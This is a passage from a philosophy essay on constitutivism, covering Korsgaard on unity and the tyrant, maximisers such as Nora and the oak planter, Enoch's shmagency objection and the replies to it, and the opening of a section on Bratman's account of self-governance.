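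Korsgaard's example of a democratic soul is a student called Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless, so he goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window and goes in to look at it, but runs into a friend who invites him for a beer. The bar is noisy and gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study. Each impulse undoes the one before, and Jeremy gets almost nothing he wanted.

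Korsgaard ranks the tyrant as even less unified than Jeremy, although he seems to be Jeremy's opposite. He pursues one thing, such as power, and lets nothing distract him. The constitutional picture suggests why he ranks lower. Plato defines justice as everyone doing his own job, and Korsgaard compares injustice to a president who goes to war without the agreement of congress when the constitution requires it. Reason's job is to direct things for the good of the whole person. In the tyrant, one desire has taken over that job, and reason only looks for ways to satisfy it. His actions therefore always come from the same part of him, but not from him as a whole.

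This explains how someone can be single-minded without being unified in Korsgaard's sense. It is less convincing as a claim about what the tyrant can do. In the *Republic*, Socrates argues that a gang of robbers couldn't carry out their plans if they were unjust to each other, and that a person whose soul is completely unjust can't achieve anything. Korsgaard acknowledges that unjust people seem to achieve things all the time.

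The oak planter also isn't obviously a tyrant. Plato's tyrant presumably has other desires that his obsession overrides. The planter has no other final ends, so her wish for oaks hasn't displaced anything. It hasn't stopped her from reflecting either, since she has asked herself whether to go on as she does and has said yes. Korsgaard could insist that reason functions properly only if it would reject an end that isn't worth having. But then she would need an account of which ends are worth having, and unity alone doesn't provide one.

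Another way to distinguish the good soul from the tyrant is by her willingness to reconsider. If she learns that keeping a promise would destroy the world, she won't keep it. But Garnett points out that she reconsiders only particular commitments, never her commitment to doing what is just. Similarly, Jeremy drops one plan after another but always acts on his strongest desire. Maximisers also change their plans but not their goal. The planter will abandon any wood, method or promise if another would give her more oaks, and Nora will change hospitals if she learns that she could do more good elsewhere.

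Garnett thinks Korsgaard conflates two kinds of unity. An agent is unified in a thin sense if she has a constitution at all, so that some of what goes on in her counts as her decision. She is unified in a richer sense if her constitution is good. Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing concerns only thin unity. Nora and the planter both have thin unity, so Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that agency demands more of them.

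### A maximand is not a form

Korsgaard's main objection to maximising is that a principle like Nora's is substantive, because it requires people to promote total satisfaction or some other overall good, which is "a substantive end, not a formal one". The hypothetical and categorical imperatives, by contrast, govern how people will their ends without specifying what to want.

Korsgaard (2024) argues in *How We Can Be Free* that if people ought to keep promises because God commands it, the duty binds only those who are bound to obey God. Likewise, rules derived from the principle of utility and facts about what causes the most happiness apply only to people to whom that principle applies. The categorical imperative, by contrast, is a test of whether a principle has the form of a law, and Korsgaard compares it to a principle of logic. Someone who starts from a thing to be maximised still has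 to explain why everyone is bound to maximise it.

Cummiskey accepts that a Kantian can't start from something to maximize, but he thinks she can end up with it. Kant thought that pure practical reason requires everyone to adopt their own perfection and the happiness of others as ends. If everyone must have the happiness of others as an end, it is fair to ask why they shouldn't promote it as effectively as they can. Kant would answer that this duty leaves people some latitude and gives way to stricter duties, such as the duty not to make lying promises. Cummiskey replies that Kantians need to show that the duty is limited in these ways.

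He adds that Nora's principle passes Korsgaard's version of the universality test. In her version, a maxim fails if the agent could no longer achieve her purpose by acting on it once everyone else did too. If everyone who needed a loan made lying promises, for example, lenders would stop believing promises, and the liar wouldn't get his money. But if everyone tried to promote well-being, there would presumably be more of it.

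This defence of Nora works equally well for the oak planter, which should worry Cummiskey a little. If everyone maximised oaks, there would be more oaks, which is what the planter wants. So the universality test can't separate a good maximand from an arbitrary one. Cummiskey's other condition, that the maximand must result from correct moral reasoning, does separate them, because one can at least argue that everyone must care about the happiness of others, while nobody has such an argument for oaks.

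### Is an action a way of producing something?

Korsgaard rejects what she calls the "production conception" of action, which she finds in John Stuart Mill. On this conception, the point of an action is to bring something about. Consequentialism can then seem to follow, because it is natural to judge an action by what it brings about, and anyone who thinks that some actions are wrong whatever their results has to explain why. On Korsgaard's view, an action consists of an act done for the sake of a purpose, and we should judge whether that act is worth doing for that purpose.

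Suppose Nora falsely tells a dying patient that his son is on his way, in order to comfort him. On the production conception, we ask how much comfort she produced and what was lost in producing it, whereas on Korsgaard's we ask whether lying to a dying man in order to comfort him is worth doing. The answer to Korsgaard's question might be no, without paradox, however much the lie comforted him.

Cummiskey agrees that this removes consequentialism's initial advantage, but it doesn't show that consequentialism is false. Nora can describe her actions in Korsgaard's way, as acts done for the sake of everyone's well-being, and say that they are worth doing for that purpose. She and Korsgaard then disagree about which reasons are good ones, and the structure of action doesn't settle that. Cummiskey seems right about this. Korsgaard's conception of action is neutral enough to fit the oak planter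 too, since planting an acorn for the sake of having more oaks is also an act done for a purpose.

### Truth before utility

Korsgaard's most original objection concerns self-deception. A utilitarian ought to value truth only as far as it is useful. Suppose Nora suspects that her work does less good than she had thought, and that she would work harder if she believed otherwise. To decide whether to deceive herself, she has to find out whether the false belief would be useful, and she must be honest with herself about that. So in her own case truth comes before utility. Korsgaard concludes that the principle of utility can't be what fundamentally unifies a person, and is therefore also unsuitable for governing relations between people.

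Cummiskey answers with a distinction that consequentialists often use, between what makes an action right and how a person should decide what to do. Nora needs the truth to decide well, but it doesn't follow that truthfulness makes actions right. He also points out that Kantians need the truth to apply the two imperatives, since they have to know whether a maxim is effective and whether they can universalise it, but Korsgaard wouldn't say that this makes the imperatives subordinate to truth.

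The distinction seems to answer the objection. On Monday, Nora can honestly work out that she would do more good if she forgot a certain failure, and then take steps to forget it. On Tuesday she believes something false, but she has followed her principle throughout. She still has the same end and would approve of the plan if she learned of it, so she is not at war with her future self as the nobleman is.

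Cummiskey even suggests that a unified self may need some forgetting. He cites Jill Price, who has an extraordinary memory for her own life and says that other people shape their life stories by forgetting a great deal, which she hasn't been able to do. One woman's account of herself is weak evidence for a general claim about agency, but it counts against the assumption that more truth always makes a self more unified.

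A related worry is that consequentialism may fail to be public, because the best results could come about if nobody believed in it. Cummiskey replies that Kantians can't be sure of avoiding this problem either. He imagines a demon who will destroy humanity unless everyone agrees to take a drug that makes them accept substantive moral principles in place of Kant's. He thinks it is an open question whether the categorical imperative would permit or even require taking the drug.

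### The missing principle

In a footnote, Cummiskey raises a difficulty that may matter more than any of these replies. A man might have two small children, a cello and a half-written novel. The hypothetical imperative requires him to take the means to whichever of these ends he wills, and the categorical imperative forbids him to pursue them in impermissible ways. Neither determines how much time he should give to each, or how he should fit them together into one life. Korsgaard calls the principle that would determine this "the missing principle". Without it, Cummiskey says, it isn't clear where the supposed requirement to be a unified self comes from.

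Nora can compare an hour of practice with an hour on the ward because she measures both by the well-being they produce. This principle makes the maximiser more unified, on this point, than the ordinary decent person whom Korsgaard admires. But the planter has such a principle too, and so would someone who maximised suffering. If having one were enough for good agency, fanatics would be better agents than fathers who also play the cello. It is more sensible to conclude that agency doesn't require this kind of unity. In that case, Nora can't use unity to recommend her way of life to other people, nor can Korsgaard use the demand for it to criticise her.

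Cummiskey therefore has the stronger argument about Nora. None of Korsgaard's reasons shows that Nora is defective as an agent. Cummiskey hasn't shown that agency leads to Nora's principle, but he claims only that the question is open. The moral law might still count against her. Suppose that Nora could save five patients by secretly letting a sixth die. She gives the sixth man's life the same weight as each of the others, so in one sense her reason takes him into account. But he could hardly agree to the plan. If public reasons have to be reasons that he could accept as the person who dies, Nora should not let him die. This objection is serious, but it is the usual moral objection to consequentialism and has little to do with her unity as an agent.

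The oak planter can't use Cummiskey's main defence, because reasoning about what everyone must want can't show that everyone must want oaks. Korsgaard can fairly say that the planter's principle isn't a law for all rational beings, but the planter can reply that she never thought it was. On Korsgaard's theory, any reason she has to spare a village that stands where a forest could grow must come from the claim that an agent has to treat other people's reasons as having force for her. That claim would give the constitutivist the reason he wants, one that doesn't depend on the planter's end. But the argument for it was that people can't stay unified over time without public reasons, and the planter stays unified without them.

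### How anyone can act badly

The connection between unity and action also creates a problem about wrongdoing. If certain principles are constitutive of action, it seems that nobody could violate them and still be acting. A thief would then not be an agent at all, so he could not be a bad one, and nobody could blame him for what he did.

Korsgaard replies that unity comes in degrees. Anyone building a house is trying to build something that keeps out the weather. If the roof leaks, he has built a bad house, but he has failed to build a house at all only if it is bad enough. Similarly, she says, bad actions unify their agents badly, but they are still actions. Korsgaard (2014), in *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, adds that a natural agent, whose mental states cause his movements, exists before a fully unified one does. His task is to unify himself, by conforming to the laws of reason,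 so that the movements count as his own. He can presumably do this more or less well.

Garnett objects that the categorical imperative, as Korsgaard argued for it, doesn't seem to come in degrees. Either someone wills her maxim universally, or she is a heap of impulses. The goodness of a constitution does come in degrees, but it involves the richer kind of unity. He doesn't think it is enough to say that everything needs unity of some kind. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash, and republics divide power on purpose, but this doesn't make the house or the republics' constitutions defective. To call the thief a defective agent, Korsgaard has to show that he lacks the particular kind of unity that action requires.

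Many wrongdoers don't seem to lack unity. Pauer-Studer observes that people who do evil often reflect carefully on their strategies and plans, and may be thoroughly unified. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, also criticises Korsgaard's treatment of evil. On Korsgaard's other explanation, a bad agent governs himself by the wrong law, as Plato's tyrant does. But Pauer-Studer argues that this conflicts with Korsgaard's case for morality, which depends on the claim that the law of a free will just is the categorical imperative. If a free will can adopt some other law, that claim is false.

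Pauer-Studer's own solution is that the categorical imperative is constitutive of morality, not of agency. She compares morality to chess. A player who once moves a pawn sideways has broken a rule, and her opponent will correct her. If she keeps doing it, he will conclude that she has stopped playing. Similarly, someone can break a moral rule and remain a moral agent, but not if she rejects the whole practice. This account allows for ordinary wrongdoing, but the oak planter could accept it and say that she doesn't take part in the practice. She would still be an agent, though no longer a moral one, and agency by itself would give her no reason to take part.

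Kathryn Lindeman argues in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2017) that the reply about degrees is mistaken at a more basic level. Korsgaard and many other constitutivists assume that a thing must meet the standards of its kind to some minimal degree to belong to that kind. Lindeman calls this the Threshold Commitment. It isn't true of spouses, since nobody stops being a spouse just by being a bad enough one.

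Houses seem to support the Threshold Commitment, because a house with enough cracks will collapse. Lindeman answers with a house that is one fault away from the supposed threshold. Just as that fault appears, a passing witch summons a wind that holds the house up. The house is now worse, but it is still standing, and most people would still call it a house. Faults often cause a house to collapse, but the house is destroyed by the collapse rather than by the faults themselves.

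She also thinks that thresholds weaken the standards they are meant to support. If one more leak would turn a house into a non-house, the demand to be waterproof stops applying at the moment the house violates it. Similarly, a man who fell apart completely as an agent would no longer be failing at anything. Korsgaard hoped that the risk of falling apart would explain why people have to care about her principles, but on this account nobody could criticise the worst failure. Lindeman argues that Velleman's theory has the same problem, because on his view a person can aim at self-knowledge in acting only if she already has a little of it.

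Lindeman's alternative is to explain what a thing is by its history. A diseased heart that can't pump blood is still a heart because of how hearts came about, and pumping blood is still what it is supposed to do. An agent could then be subject to a standard without meeting it at all. Lindeman doesn't work out the details for agents, but they matter a good deal here, because if an agent's standards depend on her history, agents with different histories might have different standards. Perhaps human beings came about in a way that gives them the function of living together on shared terms, but it wouldn't follow that a creature with a different origin, who wanted only oaks, had that function too.

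### Who decides what counts as a defect

Jeremy Fix also tries to explain how someone can be subject to a standard she fails to meet. In *Two sorts of constitutivism*, Fix (2019) argues that a kind can have essential properties that its individual members lack. One might say, for example, that dogs by nature have four legs, although a particular dog may have three. *The Error Condition* applies this idea to agency, understood as a capacity. Philosophers often say that a principle can guide people only if they can violate it. But if the ability to violate the principle were part of what agency is, someone who violated it would be exercising her agency perfectly well. Fix thinks that error must be an imperfection in an action, and that his account of capacities explains why.

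In *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities* (2026), Fix considers two traditional claims about action: that people act for the sake of something they see as good, and that they know what they are doing. Both have apparent counterexamples. A man might smash a plate in despair while seeing nothing good in it. Fix argues that an account of capacities can allow for such cases and explain why they are odd. On this account, the man is exercising the capacity to act, but not in the paradigmatic way.

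This reply to the problem of bad action is better than Korsgaard's because it doesn't require the thief to have a minimum amount of unity in order to act badly. It also lets a constitutivist say that the oak planter acts, but in an exceptional way. It is hard to explain why the planter's way of acting is the exception, since she knows what she is doing, sees it as worth doing, and does it well. To call it a defective exercise of agency, a constitutivist needs to know what agency is like when it goes right.

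People may be worse at judging this than they think. In *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism* (2026), Paakkunainen discusses theories that derive standards of excellence and defect from the nature of human agency. She argues that negative assumptions about disability distort people's view of that nature. Her main example is ADHD. If people assume that certain ways of paying attention and getting things done are defective, they won't seriously consider whether an excellent agent could act in those ways. Paakkunainen thinks constitutivists may be able to avoid the distortion, but only by questioning these assumptions and looking closely at how people with particular disabilities act.

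The restless evening of Korsgaard's Jeremy resembles a common stereotype of ADHD, and readers may be quick to see a disordered soul in it. But Garnett retells the story so that the book is a rare edition Jeremy wants to give his father, and the friend is someone he hopes to go out with. Jeremy makes the same stops in the same order and gets just as little done, but now he seems to have three good projects and bad luck.

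Paakkunainen ends with the possibility that there are several forms of agency. If there are, each might have its own standards. The planter would make a defective human being, but a constitutivist could no longer infer from this that she is defective, since she might be an excellent agent of another form. What agency requires of human beings would then not automatically give her a reason.

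## Someone who does not care about being an agent: Enoch's objection

Most of the objections so far have been that some agents lack the aim, or don't follow the principle, that constitutivists attribute to all agents. The philosopher David Enoch is willing to grant that constitutivists are right about this, but he asks why it should matter to anyone.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who listens to Korsgaard's argument that nobody can act without aiming to constitute himself as a unified agent. The listener finds no mistake in the argument, but he doesn't mind if he isn't an agent. He is happy to be a "shmagent", a being who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that agency requires, and to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," he says, and he asks why he should be an agent.

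### Why play the game?

Enoch's argument relies on a comparison with chess. Suppose someone finds himself playing chess, doesn't care who wins, and has no reason to care. A theorist then explains to him that trying to checkmate one's opponent is part of what makes something chess. Enoch thinks the player can accept this and still have no reason at all to attempt checkmate. Applied to agency, the argument goes roughly like this:

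1. Suppose that agency has a constitutive aim.
2. The constitutive aim of an activity gives someone reasons only if he has a reason to take part in that activity.
3. So the aim of agency gives someone reasons only if he has a reason to be an agent.
4. That reason can't come from the aim of agency, because the aim has no force for him until he has the reason.
5. So there is at least one reason that constitutivism can't explain, and it can't be the whole story about reasons.

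Enoch doesn't deny that people have a reason to be agents. A shmagent could even accept all of ordinary morality while rejecting the claim that its authority comes from the nature of agency.

The argument doesn't depend on what the aim is, so it applies to Velleman and Katsafanas as much as to Korsgaard. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that it also applies to activities broader than agency. If a constitutivist appealed instead to "uberagency", an activity that includes both agency and shmagency, Enoch could imagine someone who didn't care about uberagency, and so on without end. If the argument works, no activity has an aim that gives people reasons unconditionally.

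Step 2 conflicts with Katsafanas's principle of Success, according to which anyone who has an aim has a reason to pursue it. Katsafanas could reply that the indifferent player either aims at checkmate, and so has some slight reason to attempt it, or doesn't aim at it, and so isn't really playing. The reply is consistent, but it relies on the step from having a standard of success to having a reason to meet it, which is the disputed half of Success.

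### A problem without a person

Several constitutivists replied that the shmagent couldn't exist, or at least couldn't ask his question. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch says this misses the point, because the sceptic doesn't have to be an actual character with a position to defend. He compares the case to a philosopher who publishes a paper arguing that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. Her own position is awkward, but if her argument is sound, everyone else who writes papers still has a problem.

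Enoch also restates the problem by saying that constitutive norms may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. Proving that people can't avoid having an aim doesn't help, because "you inescapably do this" is no better a ground for "you should do this" than "you actually do this". This is also a problem for instrumentalists, since they think reasons come from the desires people happen to have.

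In the later paper, Enoch is also more modest in one respect. He in effect concedes that he hasn't shown that agency must be like chess, an activity whose aim gives no reasons on its own. Constitutivists can try to explain why agency is different.

### Nowhere else to stand

Ferrero's explanation is that people can step outside chess but not outside agency. Agency has the largest "jurisdiction" of any enterprise, because people exercise it in everything they do intentionally. A man who leaves the board to make lunch has stopped playing chess, but he leaves intentionally and so is still exercising agency.

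Agency is also "closed" under reflection. Someone who wonders whether to go on playing chess can put the game aside and think about it without making a move in chess. But someone who wonders whether to go on being an agent is weighing reasons for and against doing something, which is what agents do. So if the shmagent really wants a reason, he is already an agent. If he is indifferent to reasons, he might still make the same sounds, but Ferrero thinks he would be no more of a threat than a parrot taught to recite a "shmagency mantra".

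People can still stop being agents, for example by taking a sleeping pill. But a man deciding whether to take one is not a shmagent, because he wants to know whether he has a good enough reason to take it, and if he decides that he has, he will act on it.

Ferrero also doubts that a shmagent could be much like an agent. He illustrates this with a joke in which a man explains the telegraph as a very long dog whose tail wags in Springfield when you pat its head in Boston, and then says that a radio works the same way but without the dog.

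Enoch had anticipated part of this reply. He said that even if nobody can leave the game of agency, the shmagent could still play it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero answers that someone who only goes through the motions of chess, perhaps because there is a gun to his head, is pretending to play. Pretending is itself an intentional action, so nobody could merely pretend to be an agent. This seems right about pretending, but it is less clear that it answers someone who really has the aim of agency and wishes he didn't.

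Closure also doesn't show by itself that the standards of agency give a person reasons, even if he can assess those standards only by using them. Similarly, if a carpenter suspects that his only ruler is slightly short and has nothing else to measure with, he can only measure the ruler against itself, and it will always come out at exactly one foot. His inability to check the ruler doesn't make it accurate. Ferrero accepts something like this. He says that his reply disarms the shmagent without refuting him, and that closure doesn't guarantee that the standards of agency will survive reflection on them.

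### Who can have reasons at all

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) wants constitutivists to stop talking about inescapability. As long as he is in his office, he says, anything he does to leave will be something he does in his office. But that doesn't make the office inescapable, and he can still sensibly ask whether he should stay.

He thinks "Why should I be an agent?" can mean two things, depending on who it is about. The internal question is about someone who is already an agent. People ask versions of it all the time, such as whether to take a nap or stop at the third martini. A soldier who wonders whether to throw himself on a grenade is asking a more serious version.

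According to Silverstein, constitutivists can use the aim of agency to answer all of these questions, and needn't worry if the answer is sometimes that a person should stop being an agent. Suppose action aimed at pleasure. People who chase pleasure too deliberately often get less of it, so by that standard they would sometimes do better to stop deliberating. The standard would still apply to everyone who was deliberating, just as a law that orders someone to leave the country applies to him until he goes.

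The external version of the objection is about a being who isn't an agent. Silverstein thinks this version makes no sense, because only agents can do things for reasons, so there are no reasons for anyone else to do anything. He becomes an agent again when he wakes up each morning, but he doesn't wake up for a reason, and he thinks it would be ludicrous to insist that he has one. It doesn't help to say that shmagents have reasons for shmactions, because someone could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions", and this wouldn't raise any questions about what rocks have reason to do.

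The reply depends on the claim that only creatures who can act on the basis of reasoning have reasons. Enoch seems to reject this claim, and it isn't obviously true. If a man is asleep in a burning house, many people would say that he has a strong reason to get out, although he can't act on it until he wakes. Silverstein can answer that it would be good for him to get out, but that he will have a reason to only once he wakes.

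But even if the claim is true, it doesn't favour constitutivism over its rival. An instrumentalist could accept that only agents have reasons and add that an agent's reasons all come from her ends. The oak planter is an agent, so she can have reasons, but the two sides would still disagree about whether she has a reason to spend an afternoon on reflection.

Silverstein needs a further claim, which he makes towards the end of his paper. He says that, for a constitutivist, to be a reason for action just is to bear on the constitutive aim in the right way. The metre was once defined as the length of a particular metal bar near Paris, and at that time nobody could sensibly worry that the bar was a little short of a metre. If the aim of agency is related to reasons as the bar was to the metre, nobody needs to check it against anything else, and the carpenter's worry doesn't arise. Silverstein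 reports that Enoch allows for an explanation of this sort. But this explanation is a theory of what reasons are, and a constitutivist has to defend it against other such theories. She can't establish it by pointing out that the shmagent has no standpoint from which to object.

### Doing without a reason to be an agent

Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, thinks both sides have spent too long on whether the shmagent can ask his question. She sees no reason why he couldn't. A being who never acted might still be able to think about theoretical matters. It could read Enoch's paper, understand what a reason for action is, and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents, even though it would have no use for such a reason itself.

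Paakkunainen also rejects Velleman's argument that any answer to "Why be an agent?" must come from the standards of agency. Velleman compares the question to "How does one win?", which nobody can answer without knowing which game is meant. If the question is about what to choose, he says, the answer must come from the standards of choice. Paakkunainen replies that someone who will lose her home unless she loses a game of chess has a very good reason to make bad moves, and this reason doesn't come from chess. Her reply also applies to Silverstein's internal question. An agent may have to use her agency to look for an answer, but it doesn't follow that the answer comes from the nature of agency.

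Her own reply to Enoch is that constitutivists don't need anyone to have a reason to be an agent. If a hundred objects are red because of how their surfaces reflect light and how people see, explaining their color doesn't require a further red object that makes them red. Similarly, the nature of agency could explain why a hundred considerations are reasons without there being a further reason to be an agent.

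Even if there were a reason to be an agent, it would not help constitutivists. If it came from the nature of agency, they would have to explain how, as they must for every other reason. If it came from somewhere else, constitutivism would not account for all reasons.

This seems to me the best reply to Enoch's 2006 argument, because it denies step 2 without any claim about whether the shmagent is inside or outside agency. Paakkunainen agrees with Enoch about games. If someone invented a game of stealing food from children and then couldn't stop playing it, he would have no reason to steal the food. So constitutivists still have to explain why the standards of agency give people reasons when the standards of that game don't. She thinks they had to explain this anyway, and that Enoch hasn't added to their difficulties.

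Paakkunainen's sketch of the explanation starts from the widely accepted claim that reasons are the considerations someone takes into account if she deliberates well. A constitutivist could add that deliberating well is the same thing as deliberating well by the standards of agency. This second claim needs support, since a jewel thief can deliberate very well by the standards of jewel thieves without responding to the reasons she has. Paakkunainen suggests that constitutivists work out what agency is on independent grounds, and then see whether deliberating well by its standards gives the right weight to the things people are most confident are reasons. If the match were close, the best explanation would be that deliberating well by the standards of agency is the same thing as deliberating well.

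The theories considered so far don't do well on this test. Ordinary cases don't help much, because an instrumentalist view also gives someone who wants many things most of the usual reasons. Cases like Allen's are more revealing, because he has no qualms about murdering his uncle, yet most people think he has a reason not to. Velleman's aim gives the coffee drinker no clear reason against a theft that he fully understands, and Katsafanas's aim could even favour a difficult burglary. Korsgaard's moral law would rule out both the theft and the burglary, but her argument from unity doesn't show that every agent is subject to that law.

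### Thin agents and sophisticated shmagents

Evan Tiffany thinks Enoch's objection succeeds once it is put differently. According to *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019), he objects that constitutivists use the word "agency" in two senses. They mean something minimal, such as the ability to act for reasons, when they argue that nobody can escape agency, but something richer, such as being committed to the categorical imperative, when they derive norms from it. The oak planter can't easily avoid being an agent in the minimal sense, since she is one whenever she decides where to dig. But she can still ask why she should be an agent in the richer sense, and telling her that she can't escape the minimal one doesn't answer her question.

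Leffler replies that this begs the question. Constitutivists think that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it involves more than people realise, not that they have added something to a thinner kind. Leffler is right that Tiffany can't just assume otherwise, but constitutivists still have to show, theory by theory, that there is only one kind. The planter remains a plausible example of someone who acts for reasons without the richer commitments. Ferrero's reply to Enoch doesn't help here, because Ferrero deliberately leaves aside whether any norms follow from the sort of agency he calls inescapable.

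Leffler then offers two new versions of the objection. He is concerned with reasons that have "normative force", meaning that we can't legitimately ignore them just because we happen to want something else. He argues that constitutivism can explain such reasons only if people can't escape the features of agency that explain them.

One new version of the objection involves shmagents who are sophisticated enough to have practical reasons although they are not agents. If such beings are possible, Silverstein is wrong that only agents can have reasons. The oak planter suggests that this is more than a verbal trick. Suppose a constitutivist says that the planter doesn't really act, because she lacks the aim of self-understanding. The planter still compares soils, works out that acorns do better when planted in autumn, and changes her plans when she reads about a new blight. It would be very strange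 to say that she has no reason to plant in autumn.

The other new version applies to constitutivists who give up on inescapability and appeal instead to features that people are under normative pressure to have. These "partial" constitutivists needn't worry that some people lack the features, since those people ought to have them. Leffler objects that such theories don't settle which norms there are. The later paper *Rationality, Shmationality* (Leffler 2024) extends the objection to constitutivist accounts of structural rationality, which includes requirements such as means-end coherence. This requirement forbids intending an end without intending the means one believes necessary to it.

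### Four kinds of inescapability

Leffler also asks whether inescapability could ever explain normative force. Leffler (2024), in *Constitutivism's plight*, says that any explanation has to account for four features of forceful norms:

- They don't vary with changes in desire. If Ana ought to visit her father, she can't get out of it by ceasing to want to.
- People can comply with them.
- People can fail to comply with them.
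- People are open to criticism if they fail.

He compares four kinds of inescapability. Psychological inescapability is the inability to get rid of a motive. "Further factor" inescapability, as its name suggests, involves something more. Standpoint inescapability, which Ferrero defends, means that nobody can ask for reasons from outside agency. The last kind takes its name from Korsgaard's remark that acting is our "plight". As Leffler understands it, people keep facing new situations in which they have to choose, and they can't deliberately escape this without making a choice.

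Leffler concludes that the first three each fail to explain at least one of the features, and that a version of plight inescapability can explain all four. The psychological kind runs into trouble because, if a drug could remove a motive that someone had never managed to shake off, a norm that depended on the motive would disappear with it, so the norm would vary with desire. Standpoint inescapability explains what standpoint a man must occupy when he asks for a reason, but it doesn't obviously explain why he is open to criticism when he acts badly and never asks. Plight inescapability looks more promising because he keeps facing new choices whatever he wants, and he can meet or miss a standard in each of them.

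But explaining the force of norms by the plight of human beings leads to relativism, presumably because an agent in a sufficiently different situation might be subject to different norms. Leffler thinks constitutivists must either accept the relativism along with the explanation or give up both. Velleman might not mind, since he already accepts a good deal of relativism about morality. But it is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that agency would give the same reasons to every possible agent, including one who wanted only oaks.

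### Where the authority comes from

Ferrero has himself come to think that inescapability can't supply normative force. In *The Simple Constitutivist Move* (2019), he examines an argument that all constitutivists use, that anyone who engages in an enterprise has to respect its constitutive standards, or she fails to engage in it. Gold has a certain chemical composition, so someone who wants to make gold jewellery can't use brass. If she asks why she should care what metal she uses, this is a complete answer. But it doesn't give her a reason to make gold jewellery. The standard has authority over her choice of metal only if she has such a reason, perhaps because a customer has ordered a ring, and its authority comes from that reason.

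Ferrero argues that the same holds for constitutive aims. He calls the appeal to inescapability "at best a defensive move". Katsafanas tries to rescue Success by replacing the reason with a requirement to either drop the aim or take the means, and by adding that nobody can drop the aim, but Ferrero rejects both attempts. He still thinks that ambitious forms of constitutivism might succeed, but the authority would have to come from something other than inescapability. This conclusion is striking because Ferrero did most to defend the appeal to inescapability, though it is consistent with his 2009 position, since he claimed then only to have disarmed the shmagent.

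Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, thinks that people have confused two ways of escaping a norm. Suppose a chess player ought to move her queen, but she takes a phone call and never returns to the game. She hasn't done what she ought to have done, but she hasn't broken any norm of chess either, because she has left its jurisdiction. A guest who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner, however, has broken a norm of etiquette, and his defence is that etiquette doesn't matter. Hanson calls the first kind of norm jurisdictionally escapable and the second normatively escapable.

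Hanson argues that Enoch's objection is unclear about which kind of escape he has in mind. If he means that the shmagent can leave the jurisdiction of agency, the objection has some force against constitutivism about morality, since people don't seem able to leave the jurisdiction of moral norms. But then it would be a perfectly good reply that nobody can stop being an agent. Enoch says that this reply misses the point and that people need a reason to be agents, so he must mean that the norms of agency lack force. In that case, Hanson says, he has shown only that the norms of chess lack force. Other constitutive norms might have force of their own, even if nothing further explains why.

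This is a fair criticism of the step from chess to agency. But constitutivists who appeal to aims were trying to avoid brute facts of this kind by tying Allen's reason not to kill his uncle to something he already aims at. If the force of the aim is a brute fact, an instrumentalist can deny it, and the constitutivist has no further argument against him.

### An aim he would rather not have

The shmagent says he lacks the aim of agency, but if Velleman is right, the coffee drinker can't say that. His only final end is coffee, but he also tries to make sense of whatever he does. Suppose he begins to wonder why he really visits the friend with the espresso machine. He can't stop thinking about it, and he thinks he might be too embarrassed to go back if he found out the truth. He regards his curiosity about himself as a nuisance and would gladly lose it if he could go on drinking coffee without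 it. In Hanson's terms, he can't sidestep the standard of self-understanding, but he can treat it as the dinner guest treats etiquette.

Enoch offers himself as an example, calling himself a "latent and grudging patriot". He thinks that patriotism is unjustified, but the national anthem moves him and he cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He has tried to stop caring and failed. Someone who tells him that he does care is right, but hasn't answered his question of whether he should.

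A constitutivist can reply that the two cases differ. Enoch judges his patriotism by moral standards that have nothing to do with patriotism. The coffee drinker has no such independent position, because he has to deliberate to reject the aim of self-understanding, and on Velleman's theory deliberation has that aim. Ferrero made the related argument in 2009 that if someone can dissociate himself from a motive, that motive can't be what makes him an agent.

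This helps constitutivism in general but is awkward for Velleman, because the coffee drinker seems able to dissociate himself from his curiosity. By Ferrero's test, the curiosity would then not be constitutive of agency. A constitutivist could look for an aim that nobody could disown, perhaps whatever aim guides the coffee drinker when he decides which of his motives to reject. But such an aim would need to have very little content, and it is hard to see how it could give him a reason to risk losing any coffee. Tiffany's worry about the two senses of agency arises again here, within a single person.

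Suppose Velleman's aim passes the test. Its inescapability would explain why it influences the coffee drinker, including why he lies awake thinking about the espresso machine, but not why he should try to find out the truth. If an aim had authority because its owner couldn't give it up, his commitment to coffee would have authority too, and he is glad to have that commitment. A constitutivist can reply that the coffee drinker could be an agent without wanting coffee, but not without wanting to understand himself. He can accept that wanting to understand himself is what makes him an agent and still ask why he should follow that aim when his commitment to coffee is at stake.

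An instrumentalist might agree that the coffee drinker has a reason to find out why he visits his friend, if she thinks that every desire gives a person some reason, including the desires he would rather not have. If she counts only desires that he would endorse on reflection, she will say that he has no such reason. For a constitutivist, it shouldn't matter whether he endorses the aim. But she can say this only if she has an account, like the ones that Silverstein and Paakkunainen outline, on which reasons for action just are considerations that bear on the aim of agency. If that account is true, the coffee drinker has this reason however much he resents his curiosity, and he has it because of what reasons are, not because he can't escape the aim.

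## A planner with an end she cannot give up: Bratman on self-governance

Helen, the president of a small country, intends to stay in power and can't give up that intention. She believes she will stay in power only if she intends to have her rival killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* uses a case like hers to test the idea that people ought either to take the means to their ends or to give up those ends. Since Helen can't give up her end, the idea seems to imply that she ought to intend to have her rival killed.

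Michael Bratman needs an answer to this, because he thinks that people normally have a reason to make their intentions fit together. He says that doing so is part of governing oneself, which means directing one's thought and action by attitudes that represent where one stands. He thinks people could act without having the end of governing themselves over time, whereas Velleman, Katsafanas and Korsgaard claim that everyone who acts has a particular aim or follows a particular principle.

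### Plans and their norms

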